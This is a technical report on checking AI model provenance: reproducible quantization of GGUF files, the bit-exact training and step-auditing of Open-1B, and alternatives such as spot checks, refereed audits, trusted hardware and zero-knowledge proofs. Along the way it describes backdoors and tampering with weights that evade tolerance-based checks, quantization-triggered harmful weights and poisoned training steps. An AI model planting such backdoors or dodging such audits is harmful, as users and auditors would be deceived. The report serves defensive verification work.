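Most people download a mixture called Q4_K_M, which stores some tensors at higher precision than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averages 4.9 bits per weight. Publishers can override the standard mixture by choosing a quantization type for each tensor.

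### What a rebuilder needs

Liu and Tsai identify five inputs that can affect the quantized file.

| Input | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The full-precision model that the publisher started from |
| Recipe | The quantization type of each tensor |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, if the publisher used one |
| Environment | The release of llama.cpp, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |
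| Non-weight parts | The tokenizer, the chat template and descriptive metadata |

The environment resembles what Debian records in its .buildinfo files. Without it, a mismatch could come from tampering or just from a different compiler.

### The census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai listed the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Two turned out to have no GGUF model file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header, which holds the metadata. They also searched all 198 model cards for release numbers and build settings.

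| What the repositories provided | Number out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights in the same repository, and any calibration file | 111 |
| Full-precision weights there or in the stated base model's repository, and any calibration file | 148 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the build | 0 |
| Everything needed for a rebuild | 0 |

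No file's metadata recorded the build environment, because GGUF has no field for it. Publishers could have described it on their model cards, but only one did so even partly, by listing some of the build settings. Sixty cards mentioned particular processors or platforms, but only for running the model. Liu and Tsai also had AI agents look for counterexamples on 12 of the cards, and the agents found none.

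The figure of 148 is probably too high. If a publisher fine-tuned a model before quantizing it, the stated base model is the version before fine-tuning, but a rebuild needs the fine-tuned weights. Liu and Tsai also assumed that a file with no record of calibration data was made without any, although publishers can remove that record.

The environment matters more for some files than others. In 154 repositories, the chosen file used a compression type that searches for the best scale, and every such type tested produced different files on different machines. The tests did not show that the environment affects the files in the other 44.

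### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all from the publisher bartowski. The models were the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and three smaller versions of Qwen3.5. Bartowski provides the full-precision weights and the calibration file, and lists the llama.cpp release on the card, which is more than most publishers do. Each model had a Q4_K_M file and a Q8_0 file, a simpler type with about 8 bits per weight.

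They compared the files tensor by tensor. The tool writes the calibration file's location on the publisher's computer into the metadata, so whole files would have differed even if their tensors matched.

Using only the information on the card, they reproduced one of the four Q8_0 files and none of the Q4_K_M files. They then supplied two missing settings: the exact recipe, and whether the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single operations. With both, seven of the eight files matched on x86 (ordinary PC processors) and five on arm64 (the type in recent Macs). The table shows how many tensors matched.

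| Model and type | Card alone, x86 | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | All | All | All |

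On arm64, one tensor in each of the two smaller Q8_0 files did not match, because the two kinds of processor store blocks of zeros with different codes. The codes have the same numerical value, so the models would behave identically, but their hashes differ.

The recipe, meaning the type used to store each tensor, made the biggest difference. The publisher had kept some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at full precision and stored others at higher precision than the standard mixture, but the model card gave only the label "Q4_K_M". A rebuilder can read the actual types from the published file's header. Liu and Tsai tested this on all 23 quantized versions of the 0.8B model. No rebuild matched when they used only the label, but all 23 matched on x86 when they used the recipe. They also reproduced another developer's model, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, this way.

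Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and settings, but none reproduced the 7B model's published Q4_K_M file. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. For a 1.5B model from the same release, four honest rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched the published file.

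Liu and Tsai had more success with an earlier step, in which the publisher converts the developer's weights to a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing the model. They repeated this conversion for the 1.5B model and got exactly the published file, which ties it to the developer's own release. They tested this step on only one repository.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai regenerated it for the 0.8B model from the same weights and sample text, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A rebuilder therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file and a hash to identify it.

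### How fused arithmetic changes the stored weights

Many processors can do a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end instead of after each step. NVIDIA illustrates the difference by calculating x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, keeping five digits:

- Separate steps: x² is 1.00160064, which rounds to 1.0016. Subtracting 1 gives 0.0016000.
- Fused: the processor subtracts 1 from the unrounded square and gets 0.00160064, which rounds to 0.0016006.

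The fused result is more accurate, but the standard for computer arithmetic permits both results, and the compiler usually chooses between them. According to LLVM's *-ffp-contract options and standard compliance* (2025), the C and C++ standards allow fusing, and the Clang compiler does it by default. The arm64 processors that Liu and Tsai's builds target all have the instruction, but a program compiled to run on any x86 PC cannot rely on it. The same source code therefore produces fused operations on a recent Mac but not in a standard PC build.

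To quantize a group of weights, the tool compares the errors of possible scales to find the best one. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks, and a different scale can change the codes of the weights in that group.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5B model on both kinds of processor. Each machine produced the same file in all ten attempts, but the two machines' results differed for three of the four quantization types. Only Q8_0, which does not search for a scale, matched. When Liu and Tsai turned fusing off, all four types matched. The differences were inside the weights, so a rebuilder cannot remove them the way Debian's developers remove timestamps.

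Turning fusing off had almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested this on one model, with one quantization type and one collection of text.

Conventional software can have the same problem. 3GPP's *Resolve #883* reports that the mobile-phone standards body's audio code stopped giving bit-exact results after Apple's compiler began to fuse operations by default. The developers fixed it with the same compiler setting.

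### Why approximate matches are not enough

On the 1.5B model, fusing changed only 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, most of them slightly. A verifier might therefore accept any copy that is close enough. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering such a check could miss.

They first moved randomly chosen codes up or down by one. Each move typically changed a weight about 20 times as much as the rounding differences did, so a statistical test could detect the moves if there were enough of them. But a verifier who did not know the publisher's environment had to tolerate changes to almost 0.2% of the weights. In the 1.5B model, that would let an attacker make about two million changes.

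Liu and Tsai's targeted attack changed far fewer weights, only those that represent a single word, and kept each change small enough to pass the test. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three sentences they tried, though an exact comparison would have detected it.

Rebuilding a random sample of blocks would not solve the problem either. If an attacker alters m of a model's N blocks and a verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding an altered block is at least

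1 − e^(−km/N)

A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier would also have to download all of the original weights to check their hash, so rebuilding the whole file is simpler.

### What the results leave open

The rate of zero measures what publishers disclose, not whether the files can be rebuilt. Three of the Q4_K_M files in the census matched once Liu and Tsai took the recipe from the file and guessed the environment. Finding out how many of the other 195 would match would require trying to rebuild them. The trial covered only a few models from one unusually open publisher, and only llama.cpp's quantization, which runs on ordinary processors. Tools that quantize on GPUs may not give repeatable results.

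An honest rebuild reproduces any backdoor in the developer's original weights, just as rebuilding ordinary software reproduces any backdoor in its source code. Attackers can also prepare weights that produce a normal model at full precision and a harmful one only after quantization. A hash identifies the calibration file the publisher used, but it can't reveal whether someone chose that file to cause harm.

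A match also does not show that the quantized model is good enough for a particular use. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared copies of Llama 3.2 1B from two publishers, Ollama and Unsloth, on tests of using and defining rare words. At roughly 2 bits per weight, Ollama's copy lost 61.1% of its score for definitions and Unsloth's lost 43.6%. Part of the difference existed before quantization. A manufacturer that has tested one copy of a model therefore needs to repeat the tests before switching to another, even if both have the same name and type.

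### A signed manifest and the tools for exact rebuilding

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs, including hashes of the original weights and the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would then quantize the weights again and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could look up the results without rebuilding the model themselves.

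Existing formats could hold most of this information. SLSA's build records have general fields for dependencies and build settings, but no rule requires publishers to include the calibration file or the arithmetic setting. Sharif's draft format for model records includes a hash of the quantization program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different type of computer could not work out from it how to build an equivalent one.

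A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs, quantizes the model on several machines and publishes attestations that the results match. This works for copies made with fusing turned off. For older copies, the tool can reproduce Q8_0 files exactly, but most quantization types that involve searching for a scale need a file of corrections, and the tool cannot attest to those.

Some developers also quantize their own models, which removes the unknown third party. IBM quantizes its Granite models with public build workflows, and its documentation lists the llama.cpp release for the latest version.

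In July 2026, ggufpacker's developer proposed turning fusing off by default in llama.cpp's quantization code. The project had not accepted the change by September, so publishers who quantized models on a Mac still had to turn fusing off by hand.

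## A language model whose training can be replayed: Open-1B

Quantization goes through a model's weights once, and Liu and Tsai could usually repeat it exactly when they knew the settings. Training adjusts the weights tens of thousands of times, each time starting from the previous result, so a rounding difference in an early step affects every later one. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model trained so that anyone can repeat a step and get exactly the same numbers. This made training at least five times slower, and outsiders would still have to check most of the steps to rule out tampering.

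### Why the order of addition changes the weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits for most of the numbers in a model, and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- From left to right: 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Small numbers first: 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

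Real processors keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different results.

The order depends on how the computer divides the work. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processing units, then combines their partial sums. The software may split the sum differently when the GPU handles more data at once. Some of the order is also built into the chip, so it varies between GPU models. In a few calculations, the units add their results in whatever order they finish, so the same machine can give different answers on two runs. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of about 0.0001 between identical runs of one such calculation, which computes gradients (the numbers the program uses to adjust each weight).

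The number of GPUs also affects the results, because each GPU processes its own share of the data and the system then adds up the gradients. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) could repeat a training run exactly on two GPUs, but the results changed when they used four.

These differences do not average out. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the code and data for its OLMo models. It later repeated the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B to save more checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* says that the new checkpoints do not match the original ones, although both runs started from the same weights. An outsider with the same files would therefore have little chance of reproducing the original run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) adds that a retrained model can fail on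 individual examples that the earlier one got right.

### How Open-1B removes the differences

Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library whose mathematical operations give bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues describe the sources of variation they had to remove.

| Cause | Why results differ | What Open-1B does |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each type of processor has its own preferred order | Uses one fixed order everywhere |
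| Fused multiply-add | Some machines round once and others twice | Never fuses the two operations |
| Numbers very close to zero | Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while others keep them | Replaces them with zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | Each platform has its own generator | Computes each number from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Averages | Some processors divide, while others multiply by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiplies by the same reciprocal |

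In several cases, the more capable machines are limited to what the least capable one can do. For example, NVIDIA GPUs can handle numbers very close to zero, but have to treat them as zero because Apple's GPUs do.

The order of the training data also has to stay the same. Ordinary training software orders documents differently depending on the number of GPUs. Gensyn instead defined a single stream of text. Three random-number generators, all started from the published seed, choose the source of the next document (such as web pages or code), the order of the files in each source and the order of the documents in each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered pieces of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, piece m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. For example, with 48 GPUs, piece 100 goes to GPU 4. The pieces contain the same text regardless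 of the number of GPUs.

Finally, Gensyn fixed the order in which the machines combine their gradients. The cluster had six servers with eight GPUs each. The system adds the gradients within each server in order of GPU number, then adds the six server totals as ((1+2) + (3+4)) + (5+6). Standard communication software would choose an order to suit the network and the number of machines.

After every training step, the cluster hashed the data, the gradients, the weights and the state of the optimizer, which is the part of the program that uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Gensyn published these hashes, so an auditor who replays the training can check each step against them.

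### Replaying one step on one machine

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100s (NVIDIA data-centre GPUs). The run took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training. Gensyn published the full training dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for auditing the run.

To check a step, the auditing program does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

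1. It loads the weights and the optimizer's state from just before the step.
2. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's share of the data. For most of the run, that share is six batches of four texts.
3. It does the same for the second GPU and adds the result to a running total, and so on through the first server's eight GPUs.
4. It repeats this for the other five servers and combines their totals in the same pairs as the cluster did.
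5. It adjusts the weights, hashes the results and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The job can fit on a home computer because the program never has to store all 48 sets of gradients at once. It keeps one running total for the current server and a few totals for the earlier ones, and moves totals to disk when it doesn't need them.

Donaghy and colleagues do not say how long a replay takes. The training software processed about 42,000 tokens a second on a server with eight H100s. One H100 should therefore need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A home computer would take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check some of the steps.

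### How many steps auditors would have to check

Suppose k of the N steps are false, and auditors check n steps chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one false step is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

For Open-1B, N is 80,957.

| False steps | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 11.6% | 71% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 71% | Over 99.9% |

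A dishonest developer might need to falsify only one step. The developer could swap in altered weights between two steps and then train honestly until the end, so that every other step would pass. A few poisoned documents would also fit easily into a single step, which typically processes 1,152 texts. Auditors who picked steps independently would need about 240,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one false step, because they would often check the same steps. If they divided the steps among themselves, they would need about 77,000 checks, which is 95% of the run.

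Random checks work much better against changes that affect many steps. A developer who secretly used a different dataset for a tenth of the run would almost certainly fail at least one of the first 100 checks.

The paper does not report how many training steps anyone outside Gensyn has checked.

The gaps between checkpoints increase the work needed to check a single step. To check step 5,050, an auditor needs the model's state after step 5,049, but the nearest earlier checkpoint is from step 5,000. Without another source for that state, the auditor has to replay 50 steps to check the last one. Checking a randomly chosen step would mean replaying 50.5 steps on average, which would take about 13 hours on one H100.

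The auditor can also check each step replayed along the way, because every step has its own published hash. Checking all 100 steps between two checkpoints would take about 25 hours. But checking in blocks is worse at finding false steps that are close together than checking the same number of steps at random. If 100 false steps all lie between the same two checkpoints, 1,000 randomly chosen checks would find at least one 71% of the time. Ten complete blocks, also 1,000 steps, would do so only 1.2% of the time, because the run has about 810 blocks. Checking only the first step after each checkpoint is quick, but those steps make up just 1% of the run, and a dishonest developer would know to avoid falsifying them.

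Gensyn could supply the missing states on request, and auditors could check them against the published hashes rather than trust them. Saving every state in advance would be expensive, because each copy of the weights and the optimizer's state takes up about 16 GB, and all 80,957 copies would need about 1.3 million GB.

Users also have to decide which auditors to believe, since a dishonest developer could invent auditors who report that everything matched. But if one auditor reports a mismatch, anyone can repeat that step and see who is right.

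### What reproducibility cost

The table compares the speed of several versions of the training software on the same 48 GPUs.

| Version | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised PyTorch (the usual training framework), 16-bit | 1,136,000 | None |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,000 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,000 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with hashes at every step | 169,000 | 6.7 times |

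Donaghy and colleagues summarise the slowdown as about fivefold, but that figure excludes computing the hashes. The released run computed them at every step, so 6.7 times is the fairer figure. Ordinary software would have finished the same training in about four days.

The slowdown without hashes was larger on a single server, at 6.8 times. It shrank on six servers mainly because the network was slow and ordinary PyTorch lost more time waiting for it, so the slowdown would probably shrink less on a cluster with a faster network. Hashing should become faster, since Gensyn ran it on the servers' CPUs and plans to move it to the GPUs.

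Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for most of the large calculations because the reproducible 16-bit version was even slower. The 8-bit numbers seem to have made the model somewhat worse. Gensyn also trained a 16-bit version in ordinary PyTorch on the same data in the same order. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) was about 0.2 higher than that version's, out of a total of about 2.6.

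Open-1B also did worse than OLMo 2 1B, with an average benchmark score of 25.4 against 31.9. Ai2 trained OLMo on ten times as many tokens, which probably explains most of the gap. Gensyn says it could not afford to match that amount of training, partly because of the slowdown. Open-1B beat OLMo on one set of science questions, but neither model is good by current standards. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, they scored 25.9% and 26.9%, little better than guessing.

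### Reasons for caution about Open-1B

RepOps is proprietary, so auditors have to run Gensyn's own library to check Gensyn's work, and a rigged library could report false matches. This resembles Thompson's compiler attack, and the remedy would be similar to Wheeler's. Someone else could write a second library that follows the same rules, and auditors could compare the results. That would require Gensyn to document the exact order of every operation. Running RepOps on several types of processor is a weaker check, because the same company wrote all the versions.

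The published evidence is also limited. The training run stopped and restarted several times, and Gensyn compared hashes for the steps that it repeated. This is good evidence that the cluster could reproduce its own results. However, Rhyner and colleagues point out that the paper claims reproducibility for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. An outside auditor would mainly want to know whether such a replay works. Anyone with the published files can try one, so the gap should be easy to fill.

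Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote reproducible computing. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the company's technology settles trades on an online prediction market by producing AI decisions that anyone can rerun. Fees on these trades help fund buybacks of the project's cryptocurrency token. This incentive matters less because others can test the company's claim, but it is still a reason to want audits by people with no stake in the company.

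The method would also be harder to use on a larger model. At 10 bytes per weight, the state of a model with 70 billion weights would take up 700 GB, far more than the memory of a home computer. Only companies and well-funded laboratories could audit such a model, and each step would take them much longer.

Gensyn released only a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. A company that fine-tuned it for a product would need to make the fine-tuning reproducible too. Even a complete audit would provide evidence only of how the model was made, not of whether it is suitable for its intended use.

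### Fully open models that nobody can repeat exactly

Donaghy and colleagues note that following the published recipe for a fully open model such as OLMo or Apertus would produce slightly different weights. The same is true of models from Marin, an open project funded by a nonprofit. Its latest model, Snowball, has 67 billion weights, far more than Open-1B, and was trained on ten trillion tokens. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) says that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public, and estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

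This openness is useful even when training can't be repeated exactly. A hospital supplier could search the published data for its own test images, and a researcher could retrain a similar model without a suspicious dataset. But they have to trust that the developer trained on the data it published, whereas users of Open-1B can check this by replaying the training.

Existing definitions of open AI do not require such a check. The highest of the three classes in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Hatta points out that a developer could publish all 17 components in this class and users who rerun the training might still get different weights. Some Debian members object to the Open Source Initiative's definition for a separate reason. They think most models that meet it could not be part of Debian, because the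 models' developers cannot redistribute the training data.

Hatta proposes applying the strict, bit-for-bit definition of a reproducible build to AI. The proposal has seven requirements, including one for AI systems that might rewrite their own training code. Hatta sees reproducibility as a replacement for copyleft, the licensing rule that anyone who distributes a program must also share its source code. Source code is most useful if users can confirm that it produced the program they run, and training data is likewise most useful if they can confirm that it produced the model's weights.

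An exact definition would be clearer than "substantially equivalent", but hardly any current model would meet it. Open-1B suggests a more practical definition, under which anyone can repeat any part of the training, even if the whole run is too expensive to repeat.

### Whether the cost is falling for larger models

Developers can already make training runs exactly repeatable on the same hardware with little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues put the overhead at 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models, which repeats a run exactly only if the hardware and the division of work stay the same. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used fixed-order operations throughout the training of a leading open-weight model, with "minimal performance overhead". Google had already made the training of PaLM, a model with up to 540 billion weights, exactly repeatable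 from any checkpoint.

Developers have their own reason to do this, because it helps them find bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ByteDance uses to compare two training runs bit by bit and find the first operation where they differ. In one case, engineers had spent five days looking for the cause of a strange signal that appeared after about 3,000 steps. In about 15 minutes, the tool led them to a seven-year-old bug in a widely used piece of PyTorch code, which had been corrupting a few numbers at a time.

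ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 processors. Recording enough detail for a typical investigation makes training 25–45% slower, not counting any slowdown from making the run repeatable. Zhou and colleagues could align more runs than they expected, including some from different training frameworks. But they think making every part of a large training system repeatable is rarely practical, because a single library update can change the results.

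OpGuard also found 21 machines whose hardware silently produced wrong numbers, although all of them had passed the manufacturers' tests. In an audit like Open-1B's, such a machine could make an honest developer's step fail, and the auditor could not tell from the hash alone whether the cause was faulty hardware or tampering.

Getting the same result on different hardware is harder, but the extra computation needed seems to be falling there too. CertiSum, a system by Rhyner and colleagues, avoids the rounding instead of fixing the order. In the example with 1,000, 4 and 4, a computer that kept four digits would get 1,008 either way. CertiSum trains with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that the processor's running total can usually hold the exact sum. In one test, it did so for 99.2% of the results of large multiplications. CertiSum quickly checks which results are certain to be exact, and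 computes the others with slower, exact methods.

With larger inputs, CertiSum made training 12–61% slower than ordinary 4-bit training for models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but it was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. With smaller inputs, it was up to 77% slower than 4-bit training. These slowdowns are much smaller than Open-1B's, even though the models were larger. An 8-billion-weight model ended up with identical weights whether it was trained on AMD or NVIDIA processors. But the test lasted only 200 steps and used data-centre processors, whereas Gensyn completed a full training run and designed its checks to work on laptops.

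Another approach would let developers train at full speed and leave the extra work to auditors. For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU. It exactly reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion weights. The auditor needs to know the type of GPU, the software versions and how much data the GPU processed at once. Cankaya tested this only when running trained models, not when training them. Training often includes calculations whose order changes from run to run, and developers would have to replace those first.

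Methods that need less compute would not by themselves let outsiders replay a model's training. DeepSeek can apparently repeat its own training steps exactly, but outsiders cannot, because it does not publish the training data.

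## Checking a training run that outsiders cannot repeat

Researchers have proposed four substitutes for a full replay when secret data or high costs rule one out: spot checks of the developer's logs, audits that settle disputes, hardware that signs a record of the training, and mathematical proofs. Spot checks and audits require an outsider to see the data, and signed hardware records require trust in the chip. Proofs avoid both problems, but the best-documented ones for large models cover only a single fine-tuning step.

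### Training logs and spot checks

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which treats a developer's training logs as evidence. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, summarise this and similar methods. A check goes like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and notes which examples it used in between.
2. A verifier picks some of these intervals, usually the ones in which the weights changed most.
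3. The verifier starts from the saved weights, trains on the same examples and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. If the two are close enough, the interval passes.

Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept approximate matches, and forgers can exploit that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers in which researchers produced false logs that passed verification. The logs are also large. Checking every training step of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would mean storing 2.78 GB per step.

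Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for traces of the data in the model. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the verifier tests each saved copy of the model on the examples the developer claims to have used most recently. This test resists several known forgeries. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that models may not always overfit recent data, and that the method works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). Donaghy and colleagues add that either method could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples.

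*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) revived spot checks for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights, because later steps in the calculation can shrink the effect of tampering before it reaches the weights.

1. The customer specifies the job and runs part of it on several types of GPU, to measure how much honest gradients differ.
2. The provider does the training, saves its state at intervals and posts hashes of these records on a blockchain, so that it cannot change them later.
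3. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals.
4. If the gradients differ by more than the measured limit, the provider loses a deposit.

In tests on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, none of the attacks succeeded against the system, including one by an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it. That attack defeated proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. On a model from the Qwen3 family, the system increased computation by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements.

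These results are encouraging, but the limit comes from experiments, and a cleverer attacker might still escape detection by staying within it, as Liu and Tsai did in their tests of quantized models. Users of OVIG also have to trust a majority of the committee, whose members see the training data for the intervals they repeat. The deposit has to exceed what the provider could gain by cheating, but a device maker can hardly know what somebody would pay for a backdoor in its product.

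### Disputes settled by an auditor

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by having the developer record how it rounded. Suppose both machines round to two decimal places. The developer's machine calculates 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, and the auditor's calculates 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. If the developer logged that it rounded down, the auditor also uses 0.12 and the two runs stay identical.

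The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each operation and logs the direction when a result is close to the boundary. It also hashes the weights at regular intervals. Verification is "optimistic", meaning that the customer accepts the model unless someone challenges it. A challenge goes like this:

1. The auditor repeats the training on its own hardware, following the rounding log.
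2. If the final hashes match, the audit ends.
3. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes from halfway through the run. A match there means that they diverged in the second half, and a mismatch means the first.
4. They keep halving the disputed part until they find the first interval on which they disagree.
5. A judge can examine or repeat that interval alone.

For a run as long as Open-1B's, with a hash for each of its 80,957 steps, this search would take about 17 comparisons.

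The largest model in the experiments was a GPT-2 with 117 million weights, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log took up about 20 MB per step, but the auditor typically used only about 20 of its entries per step.

A dishonest developer could falsify the rounding log, but could not plant a backdoor of its choice by doing so. It could only choose among models that differ in a few rounding decisions, all trained on the agreed data with the agreed settings.

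At least one auditor has to be honest, and the developer has to give that auditor the data and weights. The auditor also has to pay for a complete training run. That may be reasonable for fine-tuning, but it does not help when a run costs too much to repeat.

*Verde* reduces the work of checking much further. The customer gives the same training job to two or more companies and acts as referee if their results differ, an arrangement called refereed delegation. The referee first finds the training step where the companies diverged, then compares hashes of the operations within that step. It repeats only the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

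The companies do not have to save every step. If they keep 20 checkpoints, they can rerun the disputed twentieth of the training with 20 finer checkpoints, and so on. The total amount they repeat is at most

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

or about 5% of the original run.

Verde works only if every machine produces exactly the same results. To make that possible, Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for Gensyn, wrote the first version of RepOps, the library later used for Open-1B. On an A100, RepOps made training a Llama model with about one billion weights take 67% longer. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight version took 126% longer. Runs with and without RepOps both used 32-bit numbers, and the usual 16-bit training would have been faster than either. Each test used only one GPU.

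The customer gets the right model if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee will still accept one of their results. The customer also pays for at least two complete runs, and each company sees the data. For a small fine-tuning job this could be a good bargain, but a developer that has spent $100 million on a training run is unlikely to hire a competitor to repeat it.

### Training inside trusted hardware

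A trusted execution environment avoids the second run. The processor isolates the training program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator, and signs a statement of which code ran. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system around this feature:

1. The system hashes the dataset, the starting model, the code and the settings, and checks the signed records of how each was made.
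2. The training program runs in an isolated environment on an Intel processor, which measures the firmware and software.
3. The system hashes the resulting model and signs a record with a key that the hardware generated.
4. The new record includes hashes of the earlier ones, so a user can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the preparation of its data.
5. A transparency log stores the record, and a verifier compares it with the expected values.

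The developer can keep the data secret throughout. The prototype fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and two models for ranking search results, each based on a model with about two billion weights. In preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer.

Verifiers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever runs the log. *Atlas* assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and does not defend against physical attacks or side channels (ways to infer secrets from indirect evidence such as timing). These omissions are serious if the developer owns the machines, because the company being checked then has the time and access it needs to attack them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can defeat the whole scheme. Researchers extracted such keys from an earlier Intel technology, SGX, in 2018.

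Limited support for GPUs is another difficulty. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most trusted environments still cover only the CPU, so they suit smaller models better than the largest ones. NVIDIA's H100 has some of the necessary features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes keys built into the chip at manufacture, a firmware check at start-up, and signed statements that a trusted CPU can verify. But Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through the processor or the host computer.

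Like AIBoMGen's records, a signed record from trusted hardware also does not show whether the data was any good.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the secret numbers much as a hash does. It then expresses each matrix multiplication as an equation between polynomials, and the verifier tests the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier chooses from about 2²⁵⁴ values, a false equation has almost no chance of passing. For functions that do not reduce to addition and multiplication, the developer proves that its results appear in a public table of correct answers.

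Proving training is harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, because a run has many steps and each depends on the one before. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a protocol for a whole run:

1. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting model and the training rules.
2. For each step, it proves that the examples came from the committed dataset.
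3. It proves that it updated the weights according to the rules.
4. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks the combined proof.

The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. These times are hard to compare with others because the description of the experimental set-up does not name the fine-tuned model or give its size.

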